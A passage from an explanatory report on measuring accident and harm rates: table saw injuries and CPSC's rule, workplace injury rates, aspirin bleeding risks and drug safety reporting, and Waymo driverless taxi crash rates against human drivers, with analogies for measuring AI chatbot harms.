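0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 / 7.19) ≈ 0.57

of its old value. A fall of 43% would have been hard to miss, even with NEISS's wide margins. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, took the study as evidence that the voluntary standard was working. CPSC preferred the trend. The study covered a single year, the type of guard was unknown in about a fifth of the injuries, and people who bought the newer saws may simply have been more careful. The guards also protect only people who leave them on. In the institute's own analysis of accidents, more than half of the injured people whose saws had modular guards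 had taken them off.

The trend also has a weakness, because CPSC did not consider changes in how much people used their saws. If owners made more cuts each year, the rate per saw could stay level while each cut became safer. Several woodworkers told CPSC that it should have measured risk per cut, since people make millions of cuts a year without incident. CPSC replied that it used the number of saws because it had that data, and that the commenters had not supplied enough data on cuts. Injuries per cut is a clearly defined quantity and would be a better test of whether a guard works than injuries per saw, but CPSC could not measure it.

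Injuries per saw was the better measure for deciding whether the rule was worth its cost, because buyers would pay for the new protection once per saw, however many cuts they made. CPSC split the pooled rate by type of saw, because the three types differ in price, working life and risk. The table gives its estimates. The injury rates are from 2017 and include injuries treated outside emergency departments.

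| Type of saw | Injuries per 10,000 saws a year | Injury costs per saw a year | Expected benefit over the saw's life | Cost of the rule per saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 56 | $411 | $3,153 | $338–1,210 |
| Contractor | 95 | $437 | $5,175 | $531–1,376 |
| Cabinet | 31 | $760 | $11,579 | $576–1,276 |

Cabinet saws have the lowest injury rate but the highest injury costs per saw, so the average injury on them must have cost far more than on other saws. Ranking by cost makes them the highest priority for protection, although a simple count of injuries would have made them the lowest.

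The expected benefits exceed the costs for every type of saw, but they depend heavily on the value CPSC placed on pain and suffering, which makes up 69% of the injury costs. Without it, the benefit for a bench saw falls to about $1,000, which is within the range of possible costs. The Power Tool Institute argued that bench saws last 7.5 years rather than 10, but this made little difference by comparison. A shorter life would mean fewer saws in use and more injuries per saw, which CPSC calculated would slightly strengthen the case for the rule.

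SawStop reported that its system had activated more than 7,000 times without a severe injury. By the rule of three, the chance of a severe injury per activation would be below about 1 in 2,300, if the company heard about every bad outcome. This is a rate per dangerous moment, so it doesn't depend on how many saws there are or how often people use them. But it covers only the times when the system worked as designed, not the times when somebody had switched it off.

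The commissioners had voted 3–1 to publish the 2023 table saw proposal, but in August 2025 the agency, under new leadership, announced that it was dropping it along with several others. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* says that such rules impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice and reduce competition. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* warns that the cost of table saws would more than double and that some manufacturers might leave the market. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*. The formal notice, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 September, contains no new estimate of the injury rate and does not discuss the old one.

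### Injuries per hour of work

Paid work is even more varied than woodworking, and it has a single published injury rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a 2025 rate for private industry of 2.3 cases per 100 full-time workers. The bureau estimated the numerator, 2.4 million injuries and illnesses, from a survey of employers. Employers can answer the survey from the logs that federal rules require them to keep of certain work-related injuries and illnesses. Of the estimated cases, 842,500 kept somebody away from work, and another 558,300 led to a job transfer or restricted duties.

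The denominator is hours. If N is the number of cases and EH is the total number of hours that all employees worked in the year, the rate is

(N / EH) × 200,000

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A bakery whose staff worked 70,000 hours and had two injuries would have a rate of 2 / 70,000 × 200,000, or 5.7. Because the rate is based on hours, two half-time bakers count the same as one full-time baker. Nobody has to record what the bakers were doing, since an hour of kneading dough counts the same as an hour of ordering flour.

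The pooled rate is mainly useful for following the whole economy over time, and it moves slowly. It was 2.4 in 2023 and 2.3 in both 2024 and 2025. Even for this purpose, it can hide large changes that offset each other. From 2019 to 2020, recorded respiratory illnesses rose from 10,800 to 428,700 with the arrival of Covid-19, while injuries fell by more than a fifth. As a result, the total number of cases fell only from 2.81 million to 2.65 million.

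The pooled rate is nearly useless for judging a particular employer, but the bureau also publishes rates by industry. In 2025 they ranged from 0.3 in finance and insurance to 4.4 in transportation and warehousing. An insurance office with a rate of 1.5 would look safe next to the national figure, even though its rate would be five times that of its industry. The same comparison would make a trucking company with a rate of 3.5 look dangerous, when its rate would probably be lower than most of its competitors'.

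Comparisons between places have the same problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-reported workplace injuries and illnesses in Oregon* (2026) reports 3.3 cases per 100 full-time workers at private employers in the state in 2024, against 2.3 nationally. Oregon may have more of its workers in dangerous industries, so the gap doesn't show that an Oregon warehouse is more dangerous than one elsewhere. The bureau has long warned readers about this, including with an earlier set of state figures (Insurance Journal, 2016). To find out how much of the gap comes from the mix of industries, an analyst could apply the national rate for each industry, which the government already publishes, to the hours that Oregonians work in it. If the resulting overall rate were near 3.3, the mix would explain almost all of the gap.

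The bureau's rate counts harm to workers but not the harm their work does to others, which people want a rate for AI to include. If a nurse hurts her back lifting a patient, that is a recordable injury, but giving the patient the wrong drug isn't, however ill the patient becomes. The low rate in finance and insurance also excludes customers who lost their savings to bad advice.

Hours suit the bureau's purpose because the worker is the person at risk and is present for every hour counted. When a chatbot gives harmful advice, the person at risk is usually the user, so the closest equivalent would be injuries per hour of use or per user. The chatbot's maker could count both hours and users, but neither count would measure the exposure of someone like the suspect in the police example, who may never have used the chatbot.

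## How harm is counted for medicines

A doctor who is thinking of prescribing aspirin wants to know how often it causes bleeding in patients like hers who take it for the same reason. A harm rate for all medicines would be of little use to her. Researchers have used randomised trials and health records to measure rates this specific for many drugs, sometimes for uses that no regulator approved. Patients and doctors also report suspected side effects to regulators. These reports can reveal harms that nobody was looking for, but they can't be used to calculate a rate.

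### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to take either a drug or a placebo, then counts what happens in both groups. The ASPREE trial gave daily aspirin or a placebo to 19,114 people aged 70 or over. It was a primary prevention trial, meaning that it treated people who had not had a heart attack or stroke in the hope of preventing a first one. *Major GI bleeding in older persons using aspirin* (2021) reports 137 major bleeds in the upper gut, 89 in the aspirin group and 48 in the placebo group. A bleed counted only if it led to a transfusion, a hospital stay, surgery or death. Two doctors who didn't know what the patient was taking reviewed each case.

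The trial covered 88,389 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). If each group accounted for half of that, there were about 2.0 bleeds per 1,000 person-years with aspirin and 1.1 without it, so aspirin caused about 0.9 extra bleeds per 1,000 people a year. CPSC's injury figures don't show whether the product caused the injury, but a placebo group removes most of the doubt about the cause because it shows how many people would have bled anyway.

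Chance affects both counts, so the difference between them is less certain than either one. The margin of error on the 41 extra bleeds is about 2 × √(89 + 48), or 23, so the extra risk could be from 0.4 to 1.4 per 1,000 a year. Researchers narrow the range by combining trials. *Pros and Cons of Aspirin for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Events* pooled 12 trials with 150,397 participants and found that aspirin raised the risk of major bleeding by 40%, with an interval of 29% to 53%. That came to one extra major bleed for every 214 people during the trials.

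The rate of harm measured in a trial applies to the kind of people who took part. Li, Geraghty and colleagues (2017) report in *Age-specific risks, severity, time course, and outcome of bleeding* that earlier trials of aspirin-type drugs after a stroke or heart attack recruited few people aged 75 or over and tended to exclude patients at high risk. Half of the patients on such treatment in their Oxfordshire study were 75 or over.

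European labels sort side effects into standard bands, according to the share of users who get them.

| Label | Share of users affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | At least 1 in 100, but under 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | At least 1 in 1,000, but under 1 in 100 |
| Rare | At least 1 in 10,000, but under 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 |

Side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the available data are labelled "not known". Wisakanto and colleagues recommend bands of about this width for AI risks when data are scarce. Justifying the lowest band still takes a lot of data. If none of 3,000 trial participants had liver failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. The company would need about 30,000 users without a case to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, and most new drugs go on sale after trials on far fewer people. The bands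 also don't account for time. A side effect that strikes 2 in 1,000 users each year is classed as uncommon after one year of treatment but common after ten.

### Reports of suspected harm

Rarer harms start to appear once a drug is on sale and many more people take it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected harm in a database called FAERS. In March 2026, the FDA moved the data into a broader system that will also cover vaccines, medical devices, food and cosmetics.

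The FDA warns that these reports cannot be used to calculate the incidence of a side effect, the rate at which new cases occur. People who submit reports don't have to prove that the drug caused the event, and some give too little detail for anyone to judge whether it did. Many events never reach the database, while others appear twice because both the patient and the manufacturer reported them. The number of reports also depends on publicity and on how long the drug has been on the market.

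These problems all affect the numerator. The database also lacks a denominator, because people who take a drug without trouble have no reason to report it. An analyst could estimate the number of users from sales, but dividing reports by users gives a rate of reporting, which may be very different from the rate of harm. Suppose two drugs each have a million users and each harm 2,000 of them. If a news story leads 10% of the people harmed by the first drug to report it, compared with 2% for the second, the database will hold 200 reports about the first and 40 about the second.

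Something like this seems to have happened with dabigatran, a blood thinner that FDA approved in 2010. FDA received a large number of reports of serious bleeding, many more than it was getting for warfarin, the much older drug that dabigatran was meant to replace. It then checked insurance claims and found that new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. Doctors were probably reporting bleeds on the new drug that they would have thought unremarkable on the old one. (In a later study of older patients, FDA found more gut bleeding on dabigatran but fewer strokes and deaths.)

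Reports are more useful for noticing that something may be wrong. Analysts can compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain harm with the share for all other drugs:

(reports of the harm for this drug / all reports for this drug) ÷ (reports of the harm for other drugs / all reports for other drugs)

If liver failure appears in 30 of a drug's 300 reports and in 1% of reports for other drugs, the ratio of the two shares is 10, and someone should investigate. This method needs no count of users, but the ratio isn't a harm rate. It would fall if many people reported headaches from the same drug. AI incident databases also lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

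### Health records

A health record shows who received a drug whether or not anything went wrong, so researchers can count both harmed and unharmed users. *Effect of Proton Pump Inhibitors on Risks of Upper and Lower Gastrointestinal Bleeding* draws on a database that covers about 6% of patients in the UK. The researchers matched each of 199,079 new users of low-dose aspirin with a non-user by age, sex and number of doctor visits in the previous year. They included doctor visits because people who go more often are likely to be sicker. Over an average follow-up of 5.4 years, they identified 1,843 upper gut bleeds and 2,763 lower gut bleeds. Matching is less reliable than a trial's random assignment, because the two groups may still differ in ways the records don't show.

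FDA does similar work through its Sentinel system. Insurers and health-care organisations keep their own data, run the analyses that FDA sends them and return the results. This lets FDA study many millions of patients without collecting all their records in one place.

Records can also miss harm. Li and colleagues followed 3,166 patients in Oxfordshire through personal interviews, daily searches of hospital admissions, transfusion records and death certificates. They found 187 major bleeds. Routine hospital coding had missed 73 of them, so a rate based on the codes alone would have been 39% too low.

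In some places the only evidence of exposure is the amount of a drug sold. The World Health Organization's defined daily dose converts sales into days of treatment. It is the assumed average daily dose for an adult who takes the drug for its main purpose. If a town of 100,000 people buys an average of 5,000 defined daily doses a day over a year, it is buying enough to treat about 5% of its people at any time, although some of those doses will not be taken.

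Even this unit depends on what the drug is for. For aspirin, the defined daily dose is 3 grams when people take it for pain but a single tablet of any strength when they take it to prevent clots. Counting tablets of different strengths as the same dose could hide a difference in harm. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The efficacy and safety of lower-dose aspirin for primary and secondary prevention*, followed Chinese patients aged 60 or over who took either 50 or 100 milligrams a day. In matched groups of primary prevention patients, there were 3.45 bleeds per 100 patient-years on the lower dose and 8.89 on the higher one. Doctors chose the doses, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the patients.

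Wang and colleagues' rates are also far higher than ASPREE's 2 per 1,000, largely because they counted minor bleeds. Before matching, only one of the 125 bleeds among their primary prevention patients was major.

### Aspirin's two uses

Doctors also prescribe low-dose aspirin for secondary prevention, to patients who already have cardiovascular disease. Lin, De Caterina and Rodríguez (2013), in *Low-Dose Aspirin and Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Primary Versus Secondary Cardiovascular Prevention*, estimated one extra upper gut bleed a year for every 601 people taking aspirin for primary prevention and every 391 taking it for secondary prevention.

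Aspirin caused fewer extra bleeds in primary prevention even though it multiplied the risk of bleeding by more. The extra harm also depends on how often people would bleed without the drug:

extra bleeds = rate without aspirin × (relative risk − 1)

People in secondary prevention start from a higher rate of bleeding, so a smaller proportional increase does them more harm. In an invented example, doubling a rate of 2 bleeds per 1,000 adds 2 per 1,000, while raising a rate of 6 per 1,000 by half adds 3.

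The next table compares Lin, De Caterina and Rodríguez's bleeding estimates with the benefits of aspirin. The benefit figures come from a large analysis of randomised trials, as reported in the review *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*. The analysis counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular disease as serious vascular events.

| Per 1,000 people a year | Primary prevention | Secondary prevention |
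|---|---|---|
| Extra upper gut bleeds with aspirin | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Serious vascular events without aspirin | 5.7 | 82 |
| Serious vascular events with aspirin | 5.1 | 67 |
| Serious vascular events prevented | 0.6 | 15 |

In secondary prevention, aspirin prevents far more serious events than it causes bleeds, even though its bleeding rate is higher than in primary prevention. In primary prevention, whether it prevents more events than it causes bleeds depends on which bleeding rate we use. Aspirin prevents 0.6 events per 1,000 people a year, compared with 1.7 extra bleeds in the health records and 0.9 in ASPREE. But in the primary prevention trials of the large analysis, it caused only about 0.3 extra major bleeds outside the brain. These studies differ in the ages of their participants and in the bleeds they counted, so a doctor should look for the one whose participants most resemble her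 patient.

We can also combine the rates for the two uses. *Low-dose aspirin for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular events in Denmark* found that primary prevention accounted for 61% of prescribed low-dose aspirin in 2018. The pooled rate is then 0.61 × 1.7 + 0.39 × 2.6, or about 2 extra bleeds per 1,000 users a year. A shifting mix of uses could distort this rate, as in the drafting and medical advice example, but the Danish mix hardly changed. The share of adults using aspirin rose from 4.2% in 1998 to 8.5% in 2008 and then fell to 5.1% in 2018, but primary prevention stayed between 61% and 64% of use in those three years.

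Age affects the risk of serious bleeding more than the reason for taking aspirin does. Among Li and colleagues' patients aged 75 or over, disabling or fatal upper gut bleeds occurred at 9.15 per 1,000 patient-years. Younger patients had six such bleeds in about 8,200 patient-years, or 0.7 per 1,000. The difference matters because doctors can also prescribe a proton-pump inhibitor to protect the stomach. Li and colleagues estimated that preventing one disabling or fatal upper gut bleed over five years would require treating 338 patients under 65 with the inhibitor, but only 25 patients aged 85 or over.

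### A pooled rate for all medicines

The United States has a pooled rate for medicines, based on an extension of NEISS, the hospital sample that CPSC uses for injuries. Budnitz, Shehab and colleagues (2021), in *US Emergency Department Visits Attributed to Medication Harms, 2017-2019*, estimated 6.1 emergency visits for medication harms per 1,000 people a year. Nearly 39% of these visits led to a hospital stay. The interval for the rate runs from 4.8 to 7.5, a margin of about 22%. It is this wide despite 96,925 recorded cases mainly because the cases came from only 60 hospitals.

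This figure includes deliberate harm, so it isn't quite an accident rate. About 69% of the visits involved therapeutic use. The rest included misuse, self-harm, unintentional overdoses and young children getting hold of medicines, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

Like CPSC's electrocution rate, the figure can show whether a national problem is growing. In an interview, *Number of Emergency Room Visits for Medication Harms Increases with Age*, Budnitz gave the rate for therapeutic use as 4.2 per 1,000, compared with 4.0 about five years earlier. With margins this wide, the difference is not evidence of a change. The breakdown by age and drug is more useful for deciding what to do. Therapeutic use of blood thinners led to 4.5 visits per 1,000 people aged 65 or over each year, and taking medicines unsupervised led to 2.2 per 1,000 children under five. These problems need different measures,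 such as closer monitoring for older patients and bottles that release liquid slowly for children.

The pooled rate doesn't help in choosing a drug because, like CPSC's injury rates, it divides by everyone in the country. The newer blood thinners cause less bleeding, according to Budnitz, but if doctors prescribed them to many more people, the number of visits might stay the same.

Rates from different countries are even harder to compare. The rate of 1.4 per 1,000 in *Italian Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Outpatients’ Adverse Drug Events* isn't directly comparable to the American 6.1, because the Italian researchers divided by emergency department charts, not people. Even studies that share this denominator disagree widely. *Characterization and preventability of adverse drug events* cites estimates that drug harms account for 0.6% to 12% of emergency visits, and attributes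 the range partly to differences in definitions, hospitals and methods.

### Off-label use and chatbots

Doctors can legally prescribe a drug for a purpose its regulator has not approved, which is called off-label use. In Britain, aspirin is not licensed for primary prevention, but researchers have measured how often it causes bleeding in people who take it for that. They can do this without anyone declaring the purpose in advance. Wang and colleagues, for example, classed patients as taking aspirin for primary prevention if they had no history of coronary heart disease, stroke or certain related conditions.

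Khlaaf's method for general AI models starts from an intended use, but off-label prescribing shows that an accident rate doesn't have to start there. In one respect, a chatbot's conversations should be easier to sort by purpose than prescriptions, since users normally explain what they want. But aspirin has only a few common uses, and measuring bleeding in two of them took large studies. A chatbot has far more uses, and most will have too few known harms to calculate a precise rate.

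Drugs also change less than chatbots do. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule year after year, so the British researchers could follow some patients for up to 14 years and still be studying the same drug. The bleeding rate can still change, because doctors change how they use aspirin. Proton-pump inhibitors cut upper gut bleeds by 70–90%, so a rate measured in patients who rarely took them would be too high for patients who routinely do. With a chatbot, both the system and the way people use it can change within months.

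The larger difference is in the records. A British patient's file can hold both the aspirin prescription and the bleed. It may omit aspirin bought without a prescription, although earlier research had found little unrecorded use in the British database. When someone takes a chatbot's advice and falls ill, the company has the conversation and the hospital has the diagnosis, but usually nobody can connect them. A hospital that installs an AI tool for its own clinicians can connect them more easily because it can keep both records.

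A chatbot company can run a randomised comparison more cheaply than a drug company can. It can randomly assign users to an old or a new version of its model and count exactly how much each group uses its version. To get an accident rate for each version, it would also have to find out which users came to harm, as ASPREE's researchers did by following participants for years.

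## The crash rate of driverless taxis

A driverless taxi logs every mile it drives, and its sensors detect nearly every collision, so its operator has the two numbers needed to calculate an accident rate. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes both. No other AI system has a statistic that so closely resembles the airlines' accident rate.

### Limits on where the car drives

A driverless taxi's operational design domain limits it to certain types of road, speeds and weather, and often to a set area on a map. It also has a single task, taking people from one place to another. Miles driven within these limits are similar enough to add together. Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of any safety claim, and Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets in places with little or no snow. Khlaaf's separate assessments for general models would give each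 intended use similar limits.

A driverless taxi can cross its operating boundary by mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways but drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 because of a routing error. There was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two of its passengers complained of back pain.

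Waymo's comparison probably omits this crash, because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes in which the Waymo made contact with something. The contact rule treats both sides equally, since police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that nobody touched. But the rate measures how often a Waymo is in a crash, not how often it causes one. This usually makes Waymo's record look worse, because most of its serious crashes involve somebody else driving into its car.

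### Crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data page. They drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The page gives the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, which together imply the counts in the table. The intervals are calculated with the Poisson method that Waymo uses, as are the airline intervals.

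| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |

Chance can't explain any of these differences. Waymo's three serious crashes are too few to estimate its rate precisely, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even the upper limit of the estimate for Waymo, 8.8 crashes, is 85% below that.

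The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, so zero is strong evidence that Waymo is safer. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and drivers no safer than average would have a 15% chance of having none.

A single collision can also greatly change a city's figure. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported in November that a crash involving two Waymo cars had left one person with life-threatening injuries. Waymo had counted one serious crash in Phoenix up to June. Because it counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, this collision could add two and triple the Phoenix total. The overall count would rise from three to five, still far below the human figure.

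### Human drivers on the same streets

Calculating the human crash rate, or benchmark, takes as much care as calculating Waymo's own. Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that its taxis use. It then adjusts for where in each county the taxis drive, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

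Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their overall rate is 1.6. If the taxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1, or 3.1. This is the same method as applying a chatbot's rate for each task to a fixed mix of tasks.

A fair comparison also requires counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet with the average driver's record would look nearly twice as dangerous if an analyst compared its rate of crashed vehicles with the national crash rate.

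Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because it assumes that 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. That figure is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be lower, by 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably understates its advantage in those categories. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

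Some critics think the benchmark is too low. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate those drivers' crash rate. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used a stricter benchmark by comparing Waymo with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than those cars and 92% fewer than all cars.

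### Independent checks

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied Waymo's peer-reviewed methods to the first 56.7 million miles. But Waymo produced the study itself, and Lin and colleagues point out that the company with the best data on a system also has an interest in the result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer of these crashes per mile. Federal rules require driverless car companies to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a "reasonable person"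 would have called the police. They judged 78% of the incidents too minor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

That left Waymo with 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable adds more uncertainty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply written rules to similar reports, and it classed 26.8% of them as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would still be about 60%.

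AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that IIHS found no such advantage in Texas, but ConsumerAffairs (2026) notes that the Austin sample was small. Waymo's newer data, from 21 million miles there, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

Jang also identified a problem with comparing injuries, which is that in about half of the driverless crashes there was nobody in the car to be hurt. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had people in it, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This gap is in how bad crashes are, not how often they happen, but it means that part of Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes comes from driving around empty. That part benefits a city trying to reduce injuries, but not someone deciding whether to take a Waymo.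 The airbag figures, which also show an 82% reduction, are more useful to the passenger because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo has improved on human drivers least in rear-end crashes. It had 88 with injuries, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of 48%. At intersections it had 15 instead of an expected 404. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front only about once for every eight times it was hit from behind. The human figures count both the striking car and the struck car in each ordinary rear-end crash, so a car that never hit anyone but was struck as often as other cars would show a reduction of 50%. Waymo's cars therefore seem to be struck from behind about as often as other cars. Understanding AI also found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury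 or deployed an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026.

None of this gives a rate for driverless taxis in general. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because Cruise, Zoox and the other companies in its data had not published their mileage. Waymo's rate would be a poor estimate of theirs. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) reports more crashes per mile for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's in San Francisco. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion of robotaxis, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

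### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, because it hasn't driven enough miles to tell its rate from the human one. Kalra and Paddock, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2016, worked out how many miles that would take. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse requires

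3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Waymo had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, the pace that Waymo (2026) gave that month, it would have reached 275 million early in July.

But those miles count only if nobody died, which Waymo doesn't claim. It groups deaths with serious injuries, so any of its three serious crashes could have been fatal. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

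The human figure of 1.09 isn't a good match for Waymo either. It covers every road in the country, including freeways and rural highways, and it counts deaths rather than fatal crashes. Driverless Future objects that one crash can kill several people, and that the number killed may have little to do with the driver. With the article's figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, counting crashes instead of deaths would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes, as Waymo does for other crashes, would lower it again.

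Showing that driverless cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that they are no worse. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance, and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 44. The difference of 11 is only slightly larger than chance could plausibly produce. Waymo would need over 20 years to drive 5 billion miles at its mid-2026 pace. *Automated Driving System Safety* objects that RAND's method relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts, though this inaccuracy matters less at 44 deaths than at two or three. If the cars are 80% safer, several hundred million miles would probably be enough to show an improvement.

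So far, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, and driverless cars may have other kinds.

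### New software, cities and roads

Waymo's 271 million miles cover every version of its software since the service began. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature such as automatic braking. The crash rate therefore describes a changing service, as the airlines' rate does. It also reflects the work of remote staff, whom the cars contact when the software can't reliably interpret the surroundings.

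Waymo's results have been steady while its service changed. In the data through December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%, while the reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 94% to 95%. In the first half of 2026, Waymo merged its Bay Area service zones, expanded its airport service and had enough data from Atlanta to include the city for the first time. Waymo takes the steady results as a sign that its safety carries over to new conditions.

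But each of these editions includes all the miles in the previous one, so a new problem would change the figures slowly. If a bad update had doubled the injury rate over the most recent 50 million miles, the rate for all 271 million would rise from 0.67 to about 0.79, and the reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. An analyst looking at those 50 million miles alone would see about 67 injury crashes instead of 34, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Waymo publishes its list of crashes and its total mileage, so outsiders can make this check every quarter, though not for each software release, because the data page doesn't break down the miles by release.

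Expansion also changes the mix of cities, and the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human crash rate, which ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities. This gives some reason to expect a similar Waymo rate in the next city, at least if it has similar weather.

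Freeway crash rates are harder to predict from past results because speeds are higher and stopping in a lane is more dangerous. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to report them separately when it has more. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this kind of change in driving conditions with credibility weighting, an insurance method that combines a fleet's own record with a broader estimate and gives the record more weight as relevant miles accumulate.

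Waymo tests each software release before deploying it, because a record of past crashes can't show that new software is safe. It sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Months after the release, the crash rate shows whether the tests were right.

### Press reports compared with mandatory reports

Most AI systems have neither compulsory accident reports nor a record of exposure, so people who want to track their harms often rely on news stories. Driverless cars have both, so the news stories can be checked against the compulsory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, whose entries come mainly from the press, with the collision reports that California requires within ten days from companies testing autonomous vehicles. McGregor, who introduced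 the database, co-wrote the paper.

The database had at most 4 new incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowing the idea from the way health agencies track epidemics. The phases run from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare incidents under effective control. They did this separately for each record, and the two matched in 15.3% of 85 months, or 13 months. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.)

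Some of those matches would have happened by luck. If two records each put half of all months in the same phase at random, they would agree on that phase in about a quarter of months. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here the agreement expected by chance was 9.7%, so κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. Someone could have learned almost nothing about the phase in the official data from the phase in press reports.

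The two records were bound to disagree in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months and California had collisions in every month. The other 39 months had 13 matches, which is still poor when about 8 would be expected by chance. California's records also include minor scrapes that no journalist would write about, while the database includes incidents in other states. Press reports might therefore follow serious crashes better than collisions in general, but this comparison doesn't test that.

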